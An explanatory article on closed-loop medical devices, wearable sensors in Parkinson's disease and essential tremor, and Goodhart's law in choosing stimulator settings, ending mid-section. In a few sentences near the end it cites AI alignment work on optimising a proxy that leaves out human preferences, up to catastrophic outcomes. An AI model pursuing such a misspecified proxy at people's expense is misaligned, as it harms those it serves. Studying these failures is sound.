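# When closed-loop medical devices improve the sensor reading but not the patient

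## What does a closed-loop medical system measure, and what is it for?

A closed-loop medical system measures a signal from a patient and uses it to adjust the treatment it delivers. The most familiar example is an insulin pump that changes its dose as glucose readings rise and fall. Other systems hold a ventilated patient's blood oxygen near a chosen level or set the strength of electrical pulses in the brain of a person with Parkinson's disease.

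A closed-loop medical system adjusts treatment according to a sensor reading, which is rarely the outcome the treatment is meant to improve. Diabetes treatment, for example, aims to prevent dangerous lows now and damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves later. The glucose reading is a proxy for these outcomes, meaning a measured quantity that the system optimises in their place. Engineers choose such signals because proxy and outcome usually move together, but the proxy can improve while the outcome improves less, stays flat or worsens. The question is when tuning treatment to a sensor reading also makes the patient better.

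### The parts of a loop

Automated insulin delivery has all the parts of a closed loop. A sensor under the skin estimates the glucose concentration every few minutes. A controller, a program running on the pump or on a phone, compares the estimate with a set point (the value at which it tries to hold the signal) and calculates a dose. The pump then delivers that dose. The patient is also part of the loop, because the body's response to the insulin changes the next reading. A pump that infused insulin on a fixed timetable would be open-loop, because it would give the same dose whether or not the patient had just eaten.

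The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices in the United States. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists ventilators that change the oxygen supply in response to a pulse oximeter, and anaesthesia machines that change a drug infusion in response to the EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. These devices are difficult to design because people differ in how strongly they respond to a dose. One person's response also shifts with illness and time of day, meals or other drugs disturb it, and it lags behind the dose.

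A loop corrects only errors that its sensor detects. Anaesthetic drugs can lower blood pressure as well as reduce brain activity, and a controller whose only input is the EEG could hold the EEG at its set point while blood pressure fell. FDA recommends that manufacturers include such effects in their risk analysis. It also recommends that they identify any case where a device will act on a single variable when clinicians following accepted guidelines would base the decision on a full assessment of the patient.

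### Continuous control and parameter search

Closed-loop systems use their measurements in two ways. One is continuous control, in which the system adjusts treatment from moment to moment for as long as it runs, as the insulin pump does. Some brain stimulators now do this too. *Advanced Therapeutics in Parkinson's Disease* (Monje, Karl and colleagues, 2026) dates the FDA's first approval of such a stimulator for Parkinson's disease to February 2025.

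In a parameter search, the system tries a series of settings, measures the result of each, and keeps the one with the best measurement. A clinician often carries out each step on the program's advice. Treatment then continues at the chosen setting until someone repeats the search. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, a review of stimulator design, compares one version of the method to trying on glasses, because patients judge each new setting against the previous ones. FDA defines a closed-loop device as one that adjusts treatment automatically, which fits continuous control best. Researchers who work on brain stimulators also call a parameter search closed-loop, because each result is used to choose the next setting.

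One system can contain both. In *Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation*, Grado, Johnson and Netoff (2018) built a stimulator controller and tested it in a computer model of Parkinson's disease. A fast inner loop delivered stimulation according to the model's beta oscillation, a brain rhythm of roughly 13 to 35 Hz. Researchers use the strength of this rhythm, called beta power, as a marker of slowness and stiffness. A slow outer loop measured the effect of the stimulation and chose new parameters for the inner loop. Both loops aimed to lower beta power, so any flaw in beta power as a marker would have affected both.

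If the sensor measures a poor proxy for the patient's condition, a continuous controller may act on misleading readings many times a day. A system that uses the sensor only to search for a setting relies on it for an hour or two, but the patient may then live with the chosen setting for months.

### From raw signal to survival

Linking a sensor reading to a longer or better life takes several inferences. For example, a person with Parkinson's disease might tap finger and thumb together while wearing a motion sensor. The sensor records the movement, and software converts the recording into a score that represents bradykinesia, a symptom in which movements are slow and small. Bradykinesia matters because it makes dressing or walking harder.

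| Step | Insulin pump | Stimulator programmed from a finger sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw signal | Electrical current from a sensor under the skin | Motion of the finger |
| Processed value | Estimated glucose concentration | Tapping score from 0 to 4 |
| Symptom | Shaking or confusion when glucose is low | Slowness of movement |
| Daily function | Driving, working, sleeping through the night | Dressing, walking, eating |
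| Long-term outcome | Complications of diabetes, survival | Falls, loss of independence, survival |

Regulators distinguish biomarkers from clinical endpoints, which come later in this chain. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the US National Institutes of Health, defines a biomarker as an indicator of a biological process or of a response to treatment. Glucose and beta power are examples. By definition, a biomarker does not measure how a person feels, functions or survives. Clinical endpoints record those outcomes or are established ratings of them.

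A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a trial uses in place of a clinical endpoint because researchers expect it to predict the treatment's effect on that endpoint. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data to validate it. A surrogate is validated when formal tests of clinical data provide strong evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific clinical benefit.

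A proxy is a measurement a device uses to choose treatment, while a surrogate endpoint is one used in a trial to judge treatment. Glucose can serve as both, so judging an insulin pump by glucose alone would mean grading the device on the same quantity it controls.

Not every sensor reading is a biomarker. The Working Group classes gait speed as a "performance outcome", a kind of clinical outcome assessment, even when ankle sensors time the walk, because the patient is carrying out a standard task. Finger tapping measured with a motion sensor plausibly belongs in the same class. When an algorithm uses tapping to choose a stimulator setting, however, tapping is still a proxy, since it is a small part of what patients hope to regain. Exercise tolerance in heart failure similarly measures something patients care about, and trials of heart-failure devices have also used it as an early indication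 of later benefit.

### Parkinson's disease and deep brain stimulation

Parkinson's disease progressively kills brain cells that produce dopamine. Movement becomes slow, muscles stiffen, and many patients develop a tremor at rest and, later, trouble with walking and balance. Levodopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, relieves much of this. As the disease advances, the benefit of each dose wears off sooner, and the drug can cause involuntary movements.

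Deep brain stimulation (DBS), which delivers electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain, is an established treatment at that stage. Surgeons usually place a thin lead in the subthalamic nucleus (STN), a small structure deep in each half of the brain, and run cables under the skin to a pulse generator in the chest. *Past, Present, and Future of Deep Brain Stimulation* (Frey, Cagle and colleagues, 2022) describes a conventional lead as having four metal rings, called contacts, each 1.5 mm long. Current from a ring spreads in all directions. If it spreads too far, it reaches neighbouring structures, such as the bundle of nerve fibres called the internal capsule, and causes side effects.

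Directional leads are a response to this problem. Manufacturers split each of the two middle rings into three segments, for eight contacts in all, so that a clinician can steer the current towards one side. Computer models suggest that steering can move the centre of the stimulated region by up to 1.3 mm. That can help a patient whose lead is slightly off target.

STN stimulation can improve motor symptoms by about 50 to 60%, according to *CLOVER-DBS* (Wenzel, Roediger and colleagues, 2021), a trial of sensor-guided programming. The usual measure is the UPDRS-III, the clinician-rated motor examination of the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale (the MDS-UPDRS-III is its revision). An examiner watches the patient tap their fingers, open and close their hands, stand up and walk, and also moves the patient's limbs to feel for stiffness. The examiner scores each item from 0 to 4, and lower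 scores are better. Wenzel and colleagues note that researchers usually consider a difference of at least 5 points between groups clinically relevant. In their trial, they examined patients at least 12 hours after the last dose of medication so that the drug would not mask the stimulator's effect.

### Why clinicians want help with programming

After the operation, a clinician must choose which contacts to use, the current (in milliamperes), the length of each pulse (in microseconds) and the number of pulses per second. Clinicians usually start with a monopolar review, which tests the contacts one at a time. *Image-guided optimization of current steering in STN-DBS for Parkinson's disease* describes a procedure in which the clinician tests each of the lead's four levels as if it were a ring, then chooses the level with the widest gap between the current that relieves symptoms and the current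 that causes side effects. Stimulation starts there at 60 microseconds, 130 pulses per second and 0.5 milliamperes. The clinician raises the current and reduces medication over time, and steers the current afterwards.

Monje and colleagues still call this kind of survey the gold standard, but it is slow. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a systematic review, reports that adjustment typically takes one year. Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021) add that trial and error leaves room for clinician bias, in *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson’s disease*.

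Nobody can test every setting of a directional lead. *DIPS (Dystonia Image-based Programming of Stimulation)*, the protocol of a trial in a different movement disorder, gives more than a million options for modern systems. The systematic review gives between 10¹⁰ and 10³⁰. The figures differ so much because they depend on what counts as a separate setting. If each of eight contacts is either on or off, there are 255 patterns. With 50 steps of current, that makes 12,750 settings for one lead at a fixed pulse length and rate. Allowing 30 seconds for each to take effect would require more than 100 hours, which is far more than a clinic has for testing. If the generator can divide the current among the contacts in steps of 1%, there are about 26 billion ways to divide it. Most of those would feel identical to a patient, so the largest figures probably overstate the practical problem.

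A search algorithm can work with a small sample. Many researchers use Bayesian optimisation, in which a program fits a statistical model to the scores so far, calculates which untested setting is most worth trying, tests it, adds the result and repeats. The systematic review reports that these searches found the best settings in 15 to 18 tests, compared with 25 for an exhaustive grid search.

Gülke, Juárez Paz and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple input algorithm-guided Deep Brain stimulation-programming for Parkinson’s disease patients*, tested a related routine with its own proprietary rule for choosing the next setting. It first tests ring-shaped stimulation at three preset positions along the lead. The program uses the scores to map expected results and propose a new setting, at first far from those already tested and later close to the most promising ones. If the best level has segmented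 contacts, the program repeats the process with different directions around the lead, starting from four presets. It stops when its next proposal is very close to a setting it has already tried. A typical patient went through 37 settings across both sides of the brain in 1.7 hours.

The algorithm also needs an objective function, the formula it uses to score each setting. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* notes that there is no standard objective function for clinically evaluating stimulator settings. An efficient search finds the setting with the best score, but that setting may not be best for the patient if the score doesn't reflect the patient's condition well.

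### Three yardsticks for a stimulator setting

Researchers have judged device settings by a sensor score, by a clinical rating and by distance from an anatomical target. All three measure benefit imperfectly.

A sensor score is quick to get and does not vary with the examiner. The finger-mounted sensor that Gülke and colleagues used records 15 seconds of finger tapping, hand grasping or tremor at rest, and its software grades the movement from 0 to 4. It does not measure walking, balance or speech.

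The UPDRS-III covers more of the body and is closer to what a neurologist means by improvement, but its steps are coarse. A movement can look better to an experienced examiner without changing the score of any item, and Wenzel and colleagues report that their blinded physician saw such differences. Clinicians also cannot directly assess symptoms that only the patient knows about, such as pain or fatigue.

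The anatomical target, or sweet spot, is the location where stimulation is likely to work best, estimated from earlier patients' scans and results. A program can calculate the distance to it from a scan, without testing the patient. Programming from images is also fast. In *Sustained Therapeutic Benefits Using Image‐Guided Programming at Activation of Deep Brain Stimulation*, the first session took about 39 minutes on average for both leads. But distance predicts benefit only weakly. Wenzel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between distance and clinical improvement, which means distance explains about 9% of the variation. This may be partly because distance reduces anatomy to one number. In *Probabilistic mapping of the antiparkinsonian effects of pallidal deep brain stimulation*, a study of a different brain target, distance from the sweet spot explained 22% of the variance, while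 a full map of better and worse locations explained 72%.

Two settings can also be equivalent on one measure and different on another. Among Gülke and colleagues' patients, the settings from the algorithm and those from ordinary care led to similar UPDRS-III scores, but in a computer model, the regions of brain tissue they stimulated mostly did not overlap.

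## How closely do wearable sensors track the symptoms that matter to patients?

Readings from wrist-worn sensors usually match clinicians' assessments of whether a treatment has helped a group of patients. They match much less closely on how much it has helped each person, which matters because a device that adjusts treatment must do so for individual patients. Part of the mismatch comes from how software converts motion into a score.

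### From motion to a score

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, and a gyroscope measures how fast the device is rotating. On the wrist, each records tremor, voluntary movement and the jolts of a car journey in a single signal. Software can separate some of these by frequency. According to *Toward objective monitoring of Parkinson's disease motor symptoms using a wearable device*, tremor typically falls between 3.5 and 8 cycles per second (Hz) and voluntary movement below about 3 Hz. A filter that keeps only the higher band removes most voluntary movement.

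Timmermans, Terranova and colleagues (2025), in *A generalizable and open-source algorithm for real-life monitoring of tremor*, describe the remaining steps. They filmed 24 people with Parkinson's disease and 24 without it at home, each wearing a wrist gyroscope. Research assistants marked on the video when tremor was present, and a neurologist checked their work. The software cuts the gyroscope trace into four-second windows and calculates how much of the motion in each window occurs at each frequency. It then condenses the result into 12 numbers, called features, which describe the shape of the frequency pattern but not its overall size. This helps the method work on different devices. A logistic regression combines the features into a probability:

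P(tremor) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₂x₁₂))

Here x₁ to x₁₂ are the features, and b₀ to b₁₂ are weights that the researchers fitted to the video labels. A window counts as tremor if the probability is above a cut-off, the strongest frequency is between 3 and 7 Hz, and the arm is making no other large movement. The weekly score, called tremor time, is the percentage of inactive daytime windows that count as tremor.

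The detector found 61% of the windows with tremor and correctly rejected 97% of those without it. Among people without Parkinson's disease, brushing teeth, washing dishes or stirring tea sometimes triggered false detections. If a person trembled 10% of the time, about three in ten detections would be false at those rates.

Other researchers fit their models to severity ratings. *Wearable Sensors for Estimation of Parkinsonian Tremor Severity during Free Body Movements* (Hssayeni, Jimenez-Shahed and colleagues, 2019) used machine learning to estimate overall tremor in freely moving patients, which clinicians score as part of the UPDRS-III. A model trained this way learns to predict the score a clinician would have given, so it also learns any errors that clinicians share.

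Slowness of movement (bradykinesia) has no characteristic frequency, so software has to infer it from the size and timing of movements. The Personal KinetiGraph (PKG), a wrist-worn accelerometer, does this for each two-minute period, usually over six days. Von Below, Wallerstedt and Bergquist explain in *Wearable sensor measurements in relation to clinical characteristics and mortality* (2026) that the PKG's bradykinesia score rises when movements are smaller, accelerate less and are further apart. Pain or an old injury can also slow a person's movements, and the algorithm can only partly distinguish this from slowness caused by Parkinson's disease.

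### Essential tremor before and after stimulation

In essential tremor, a separate disorder from Parkinson's disease, the hands shake mainly during use. Surgeons offer DBS when drugs fail. *Clinical Scales and Wearable Sensors in Patients with Essential Tremor* (Jiltsova, Hauffman and Nyholm, 2026) followed 45 patients in Uppsala, Sweden, from before surgery until 9 to 12 months after it. The study used the Essential Tremor Rating Assessment Scale (TETRAS), which combines patients' reports of daily activities with an observer's rating of their performance. Patients also wore a PKG on the more affected arm for six days, once before surgery and again at follow-up.

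| Median result | Before surgery | After surgery | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TETRAS total | 54 | 24.5 | 55% |
| TETRAS daily activities | 29 | 10 | 66% |
| TETRAS performance | 24.3 | 13.5 | 44% |
| Time with tremor (PKG) | 8.4% | 3.4% | 59% |

The scale and the watch showed almost the same improvement for the group, but their results for individual patients matched less closely. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put patients in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation between TETRAS and time with tremor was 0.35 before surgery and 0.47 after it. The correlation between patients' percentage changes on the two measures was only 0.12. With 45 patients, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a moderate one.

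Group averages can match even when individual results do not. Suppose one patient improves by 80% on the scale and 40% on the watch, while another improves by 40% on the scale and 80% on the watch. The average improvement is 60% on both measures, but the patient who improved more on the scale improved less on the watch.

Measurement error makes such disagreements more common. A change is the difference between two readings, so it contains the errors of both, but subtracting one from the other removes much of the stable difference between patients. If the spread of scores is the same at both visits, the reliability of a change is (r − c) / (1 − c), where r is the reliability of a single reading and c is the correlation between the two readings. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.6, the reliability of the change is 0.5. If both measures had that reliability, their changes would be expected to correlate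 at no more than 0.5, even if the true changes matched perfectly. Percentage changes are also a problem when the starting value is small, because a patient whose time with tremor rises from 2% to 3% has worsened by 50%.

Some of the disagreement may be real, because the two measures record different things. TETRAS rates tremor severity and how much the tremor interferes with daily life. The PKG records how often tremor occurs, whatever the person is doing. Jiltsova and colleagues suggest that patients who improve may resume activities they had avoided, and so spend more time with tremor despite functioning better. This is plausible for a tremor that appears when the hands are in use, although the study did not test it. A program that chose stimulator settings by tremor time alone could then reject a setting that had allowed someone to start cooking again.

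Patients' own reports also improved unevenly. The proportion with no problems in their usual activities rose from 39% to 80%, but 30% of patients rated their overall health lower after surgery than before. Reducing tremor evidently does not always make people feel healthier, since other illnesses and worries also affect that rating.

The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement was due to stimulation. Only 45 of the 70 people who consented had complete data, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The PKG was designed for Parkinson's disease, and nobody has specifically validated it for essential tremor. If it detects essential tremor poorly, that alone would weaken the correlations.

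### Wearable scores in Parkinson's disease

Correlations are often weak in Parkinson's disease too, even with devices designed for it. Von Below and colleagues invited a random quarter of the patients at specialist clinics in western Sweden and obtained 281 PKG recordings. Higher bradykinesia scores went with worse disability and more difficulty in daily activities, but almost all correlations between PKG measures and clinical or patient-reported measures were below 0.4. The exception was time with tremor, which correlated at 0.52 with patients' reports of tremor.

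Much higher figures have come from very small samples. *Clinical Validity of Wrist‐ and Trunk‐Worn Sensor‐Derived Data Models in Parkinson's Disease* (Sun, Day and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations above 0.7 between sensor data and ratings of daily function and quality of life, but the wrist data came from six people and the trunk data from eight. With six people, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The researchers also compared many sensor features with many clinical items, so some high correlations would be expected by chance.

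Those figures compare patients with one another at a single time. Treatment decisions depend on change within a patient, which Timmermans, Bucur and colleagues (2026) measured in *Daily‐Life, Sensor‐Derived Tremor Measures Are Sensitive to Progression in Early Parkinson's Disease*. They followed 540 people with early Parkinson's disease, who wore a watch for up to two years. Among the 375 with the necessary data, the change in tremor time correlated at 0.17 with the change in patients' ratings of their own tremor. The correlations for clinicians' ratings were also low, at 0.04 to 0.19. The patients' rating is a single question with few possible answers, so it may miss changes that matter. A sensor may also detect changes too small for patients to notice.

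Scores from the same watch can move in opposite directions. In medicated patients with tremor, tremor time fell slightly over the two years, while tremor power rose slightly. Clinicians' ratings of tremor without medication also worsened slightly. The researchers suggest that tremor time mostly reflects the hours when medication is working, and that the strongest tremor reflects the hours when it is not. A system tuned to tremor time could therefore record an improvement while the patient's strongest tremor got worse.

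Quality of life depends on more than movement, and its link with wearable scores is even weaker. Hansen, Bergquist and Thomsen (2026), in *Weekly Variability of an Objective Bradykinesia Score in Parkinson's Disease*, recorded 80 patients in six separate periods over about ten weeks. They found no significant relationship between how much a patient's bradykinesia score varied and the patient's quality of life at the end. However, most scores were stable, which would make a relationship hard to detect.

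Their data are more useful for judging when a change in the score is unusual. From one recording to the next, 95% of changes fell between −4.3 and +4.4 points. An expert panel has proposed 25 as the upper limit for controlled bradykinesia, and the median score in western Sweden was 29.8. A typical patient is therefore 4.8 points above the target, which is barely larger than the ordinary variation between recordings.

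### What a week of recording adds

Clinic ratings are an imperfect standard for judging a sensor. *Cross-evaluation of wearable data for use in Parkinson's disease research* reports that patients usually have one to three formal assessments a year. Each lasts minutes, and tremor varies with stress, movement and the time since the last dose. Examiners can also score the same movement differently. A low correlation between sensor readings and clinic ratings may therefore reflect errors in the ratings as well as in the sensor.

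Diaries cover the hours between visits, but they have their own errors. Patients usually mark each half-hour as "off", when symptoms have returned because the medication has worn off, or "on", with or without involuntary movements. *Objective Observer vs. Patient Motor State Assessments Using the PD Home Diary* compared the diaries of 40 patients with those of trained observers. The two sets gave similar results for the group. For individual patients, agreement was good for "off" time (0.77, where 1 is perfect) but weaker for "on" time (0.52 without involuntary movements and 0.45 with them). One reason may be that many patients are not fully aware of their own involuntary movements or tremor, as Nesser, van der Linden and colleagues note in *Continuous observation of Parkinsonian symptoms using symptom diaries & wearable accelerometry* (2026).

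A watch avoids some of these problems because it records for days and does not depend on memory. In the 2025 study by Timmermans and colleagues, tremor time was almost identical from one week to the next, with a reliability of 0.98. This consistency makes slow changes easier to detect. In the two-year study, Timmermans and colleagues calculated the standardised response mean, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. After two years, this ratio among untreated patients with tremor was 0.67 to 1.09 for the sensor measures and 0.21 to 0.41 for ratings by clinicians and patients. Doubling the ratio cuts the number of patients a trial needs to roughly a quarter, so a sensor could make trials of new drugs much smaller.

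However, a measure can be consistent and sensitive without being a good guide to treatment. The watch detected progression very well, but its readings agreed only weakly with patients' reports of whether their tremor had changed. A very repeatable score may also include the same error each time, such as counting a patient's daily tea-stirring as tremor.

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

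The wearable result closest to a long-term outcome comes from the Swedish random sample. von Below and colleagues found that 54% of patients with a bradykinesia score above 25 in a single six-day recording died within about eight years, compared with 32% of those with lower scores. After adjustment for age and sex, a score above 25 was associated with a death rate 1.8 times as high.

It has several possible explanations. Patients with high scores may have had more severe Parkinson's disease, or other illnesses that both slowed them down and shortened their lives. They were also taking less medication, so some may have been undertreated. More medication might help an undertreated patient, but it would do little for someone whose slowness came from heart disease or arthritis. The study couldn't distinguish between these explanations because it had no data on other illnesses or causes of death.

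Researchers can test this by using the score to guide treatment and then measuring the outcome separately. Von Below and colleagues cite one such single-blinded trial of 154 patients, in which movement improved more when clinicians aimed for PKG targets than when they relied on clinical assessment alone. That result supports using the score to adjust medication but does not show an effect on survival. The mortality figures cannot show one either, because they compare different people. Patients with lower scores lived longer, but lowering a patient's score might not lengthen their life.

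## Why can improving a sensor reading fail to improve the outcome?

Even when a sensor reading can predict how well patients do, a device that improves the reading may not help them. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it more simply: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both statements are known as Goodhart's law.

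The link between a sensor reading and the patient's outcome can break down for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Its examples include wind-speed gauges and school tests, but all four mechanisms also occur in medicine.

| Mechanism | How proxy and outcome part | Medical example |
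| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also favours lucky measurement errors | The best of many stimulator settings owes part of its tapping score to chance |
| Extremal | Optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which it tracked the outcome | Lowering glucose helps a patient at 250 mg/dL but endangers one at 70 |
| Causal | The treatment changes the proxy by a route that does not improve the outcome | Paracetamol lowers a fever but does not kill the bacteria behind it |
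| Adversarial | Someone with different goals acts on the proxy | A clinic that earns a bonus for low average glucose turns away patients with unstable diabetes |

An insulin pump has no goals of its own, so adversarial failure has to come from people or organizations that do, such as manufacturers, clinics or patients. Manheim and Garrabrant compare badly designed rewards to a story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The clinic in the table responds to its bonus in a similar way, and its patients' average glucose falls without any patient getting better. Regressional, extremal and causal failures need no conflict of interest and can happen even when a device works exactly as its designers intended.

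### Choosing the best of 18 settings

Suppose a clinician tests 18 stimulator settings, about as many as a Bayesian search needs, and keeps the one with the best score. Each score is the sum of a true benefit and a measurement error:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measured score, G is the setting's true benefit compared with the average setting, and ξ is the error, which is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Higher values are better. We assume G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1.

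The largest of 18 independent draws from such a distribution averages 1.82, so perfect measurement would give the patient an average benefit of 1.82. The scores vary more than the true benefits, with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the highest score averages 1.41 × 1.82 = 2.57. True benefit accounts for half the variance in the scores, so on average half of the highest score is real benefit. The patient therefore gains 1.29 on average, about 70% of what perfect measurement would have given.

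| Method | Average winning score | Average true benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick a setting at random | 0 | 0 |
| Test 18 settings once each | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Test 18 settings twice each and average the scores | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Test 36 settings once each | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Test 18 settings with perfect measurement | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Testing 18 settings twice takes as long as testing 36 settings once, and the patient benefits almost equally. But the winning score overstates the benefit by about 0.7 when the clinician tests 18 settings twice and by 1.5 when the clinician tests 36 once. Someone who judged the two methods by their winning scores would wrongly prefer testing 36 settings once.

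*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a general rule for this model. If ρ is the correlation between score and true benefit, the real share of the winner's apparent gain is ρ². In the example, ρ is 0.71, so about half of the apparent gain is real. If ρ were 0.3, only 9% would be. The relevant correlation is across settings within one patient, which may be higher or lower than the correlations between patients that most wearable studies report.

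Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse, a term that James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in 2006. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate tends to fall short of it, because an option is more likely to rank first when error has inflated its estimate. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the average shortfall after an error in their original simulation had understated it. They considered three options whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 1. When all three are equally good, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. When their true values are 1 apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, the average shortfall is 0.07.

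The more options are compared, the more the winner's score tends to overstate its true value. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that with 30 equally good options, the average overstatement is about twice the standard deviation of the errors in the scores. With 18 equally good settings, it would be 1.82 times the standard deviation, and the search would have achieved nothing despite the winner's high score.

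### Correcting for luck

One remedy is to pull each score towards a prior estimate, meaning the value that seemed likely before the test. A blogger who writes as titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, explains Smith and Winkler's formula for this:

corrected value = α × score + (1 − α) × prior, where α = 1 / (1 + (σₑ / σₜ)²)

Here σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors and σₜ is that of the true values. In the 18-setting example they are equal, so α is one half. If the prior is 0, the correction reduces the winning score from 2.57 to 1.29, which is correct on average. It doesn't change which setting wins, because it shrinks every score by the same proportion.

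Correcting for noise can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose σₜ is 1 and one setting scores 2 after many repetitions, with an error of 0.5, while another scores 3 after a single hurried test, with an error of 2. Their corrected values are 1.6 and 0.6, so the setting with the lower score is the better choice. In titotal's simulation of charities, half the charities had errors four times as large as the rest but were no better on average. One of these charities had the highest estimate 93% of the time. A stimulator search could similarly favour the settings that the clinician measured least carefully.

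This correction is hard to use because nobody can directly observe how much the true benefits vary. The errors in different tests may also be related, for example if the patient gets more tired with each test. Retesting the chosen setting is simpler. The new score wasn't used to choose the setting, so selection cannot have inflated it.

### Can noise alone make a patient worse?

Independent noise reduces the gain from a search, but on average the search still does at least as well as picking a setting at random. For any given error, a setting with more true benefit scores higher, so it is at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one. This holds for any distribution of errors.

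Switching to the setting a search algorithm picks can still leave a patient worse off if their clinician had already found a good one. For example, a patient whose existing setting has a true benefit of 1.5 would lose slightly, on average, by switching to an algorithm's pick with a true benefit of 1.29. A fair test of a search algorithm therefore measures both its pick and the standard-of-care setting again and compares the new results.

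Very large errors can also make a longer search worse than a shorter one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether this happens depends on how common extreme errors are. When errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and benefit among the top-scoring options weakens only very slowly as selection gets stricter. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme benefits, that correlation can become negative, and stricter selection then loses some of the earlier gain.

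A loose sensor could have this effect. Suppose its strap slips in 1 test out of 50, and the software records the missing movement as no tremor. The setting being tested then gets a better score than any real result. In a search of 18 settings, there is a 30% chance of at least one slip, and if one happens, the chosen setting is effectively random. Slips reduce the average benefit from 1.29 to about 0.9. In a search of 100 settings, the chance of at least one slip is 87%, and the average benefit falls from 1.8 to about 0.2.

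El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which optimisation does unlimited harm. Here the errors are no longer independent of the true value, and the most extreme ones occur where that value is worst. A stimulator would have the same problem if the settings that harmed a patient most also inflated the sensor score most.

### Pushing a signal outside its usual range

Extremal failure can occur even when the sensor is perfectly accurate. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of goal-directed systems, compares regressional failure to interpolation (estimating values within the range of the data) and extremal failure to extrapolation (estimating values beyond it). Statistical corrections can deal with noise within that range, but they provide little information about what happens outside it.

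Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways that improving a reading can fail to improve the outcome. One is that the model of the relationship between the two is too simple. If researchers studied only patients with glucose between 150 and 300 mg/dL, a straight line might fit the data well, and its slope would imply that lower glucose is always better. A controller that followed the line would eventually cause dangerously low glucose. A controller with a set point avoids this because it aims for a target value rather than the lowest possible reading.

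The other reason is that the relationship between the reading and the outcome changes at some point. A pulse oximeter estimates the percentage of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, that is carrying oxygen. The reading is a useful guide to how much oxygen a patient has until it gets close to 100%. After that, extra oxygen can raise the pressure of oxygen in the blood several times over while the reading barely moves, so a reading near 100% can mean that the patient has enough oxygen or far too much.

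### What the score leaves out

A tapping score measures slowness, so a search that uses only this score has no information about stiffness, speech or side effects. Leaving these out does no harm if they improve along with the score, as when the current that speeds up tapping also relieves stiffness.

Omissions become dangerous when the measured benefit and the omitted one compete. A higher current might continue to improve hand movement while spreading to nearby nerve fibres and making speech less clear. These invented numbers show how that could affect the choice of setting:

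| Current | Improvement in hand movement | Harm to speech | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 mA | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 mA | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 mA | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 mA | 10 | 12 | −2 |

A search that scores only hand movement would choose 4 mA, which leaves the patient worse off than no stimulation. Measuring movement perfectly or retesting each setting would not change that choice, because the score doesn't include the harm to speech.

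Past data might not reveal the omission. If clinicians rarely set the current above 2 mA, researchers would find that patients with better hand movement also had a better overall result. The omission would then cause an extremal failure when an algorithm tried higher currents.

The outcome also depends on how far the search pushes the score. A clinician who stopped at the first setting with an improvement of at least 7 would choose 2 mA, the best setting in the table, without measuring speech. Researchers have studied a similar problem in AI. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) recounts that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalised the idea that leaving some human preferences out of a system's goal can be catastrophic when the system uses its resources optimally.

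A designer can cap the current or add speech to the objective function. Adding speech requires deciding how much speech loss to accept for a given improvement in hand movement, and patients will differ. A watchmaker might accept slurred speech for steadier hands, while a teacher might not.

### Changing the signal without helping the patient

Lowering a patient's bradykinesia score might not lengthen their life, even though patients with lower scores lived longer. More generally, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states mathematically that the policy with the highest expected proxy need not best achieve the goal, even if the proxy and the goal are correlated in existing data.

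Manheim and Garrabrant describe three causal routes to this failure. In one, someone changes the measurement directly, as when a patient drinks iced water before using an oral thermometer. In another, someone acts on a step between the illness and the measurement. Paracetamol, for example, lowers a fever by acting on the body's temperature control while the infection continues. It may still make the patient more comfortable, but temperature becomes a poorer guide to whether the infection is clearing.

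A device can also act on a shared cause of the sensor reading and the outcome. As each dose of levodopa wears off, tapping and walking both get worse, so a tapping score can indicate how well a patient is walking. If steadier medication removes those swings, both may improve. The remaining changes in tapping might then come mostly from tiredness or a sore wrist, which have little to do with walking. Using the tapping score to adjust the dose further could then be pointless, even though the first adjustments helped.

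These routes can be written as a simple sum when the effects are linear:

effect on the outcome = (a × b) + c

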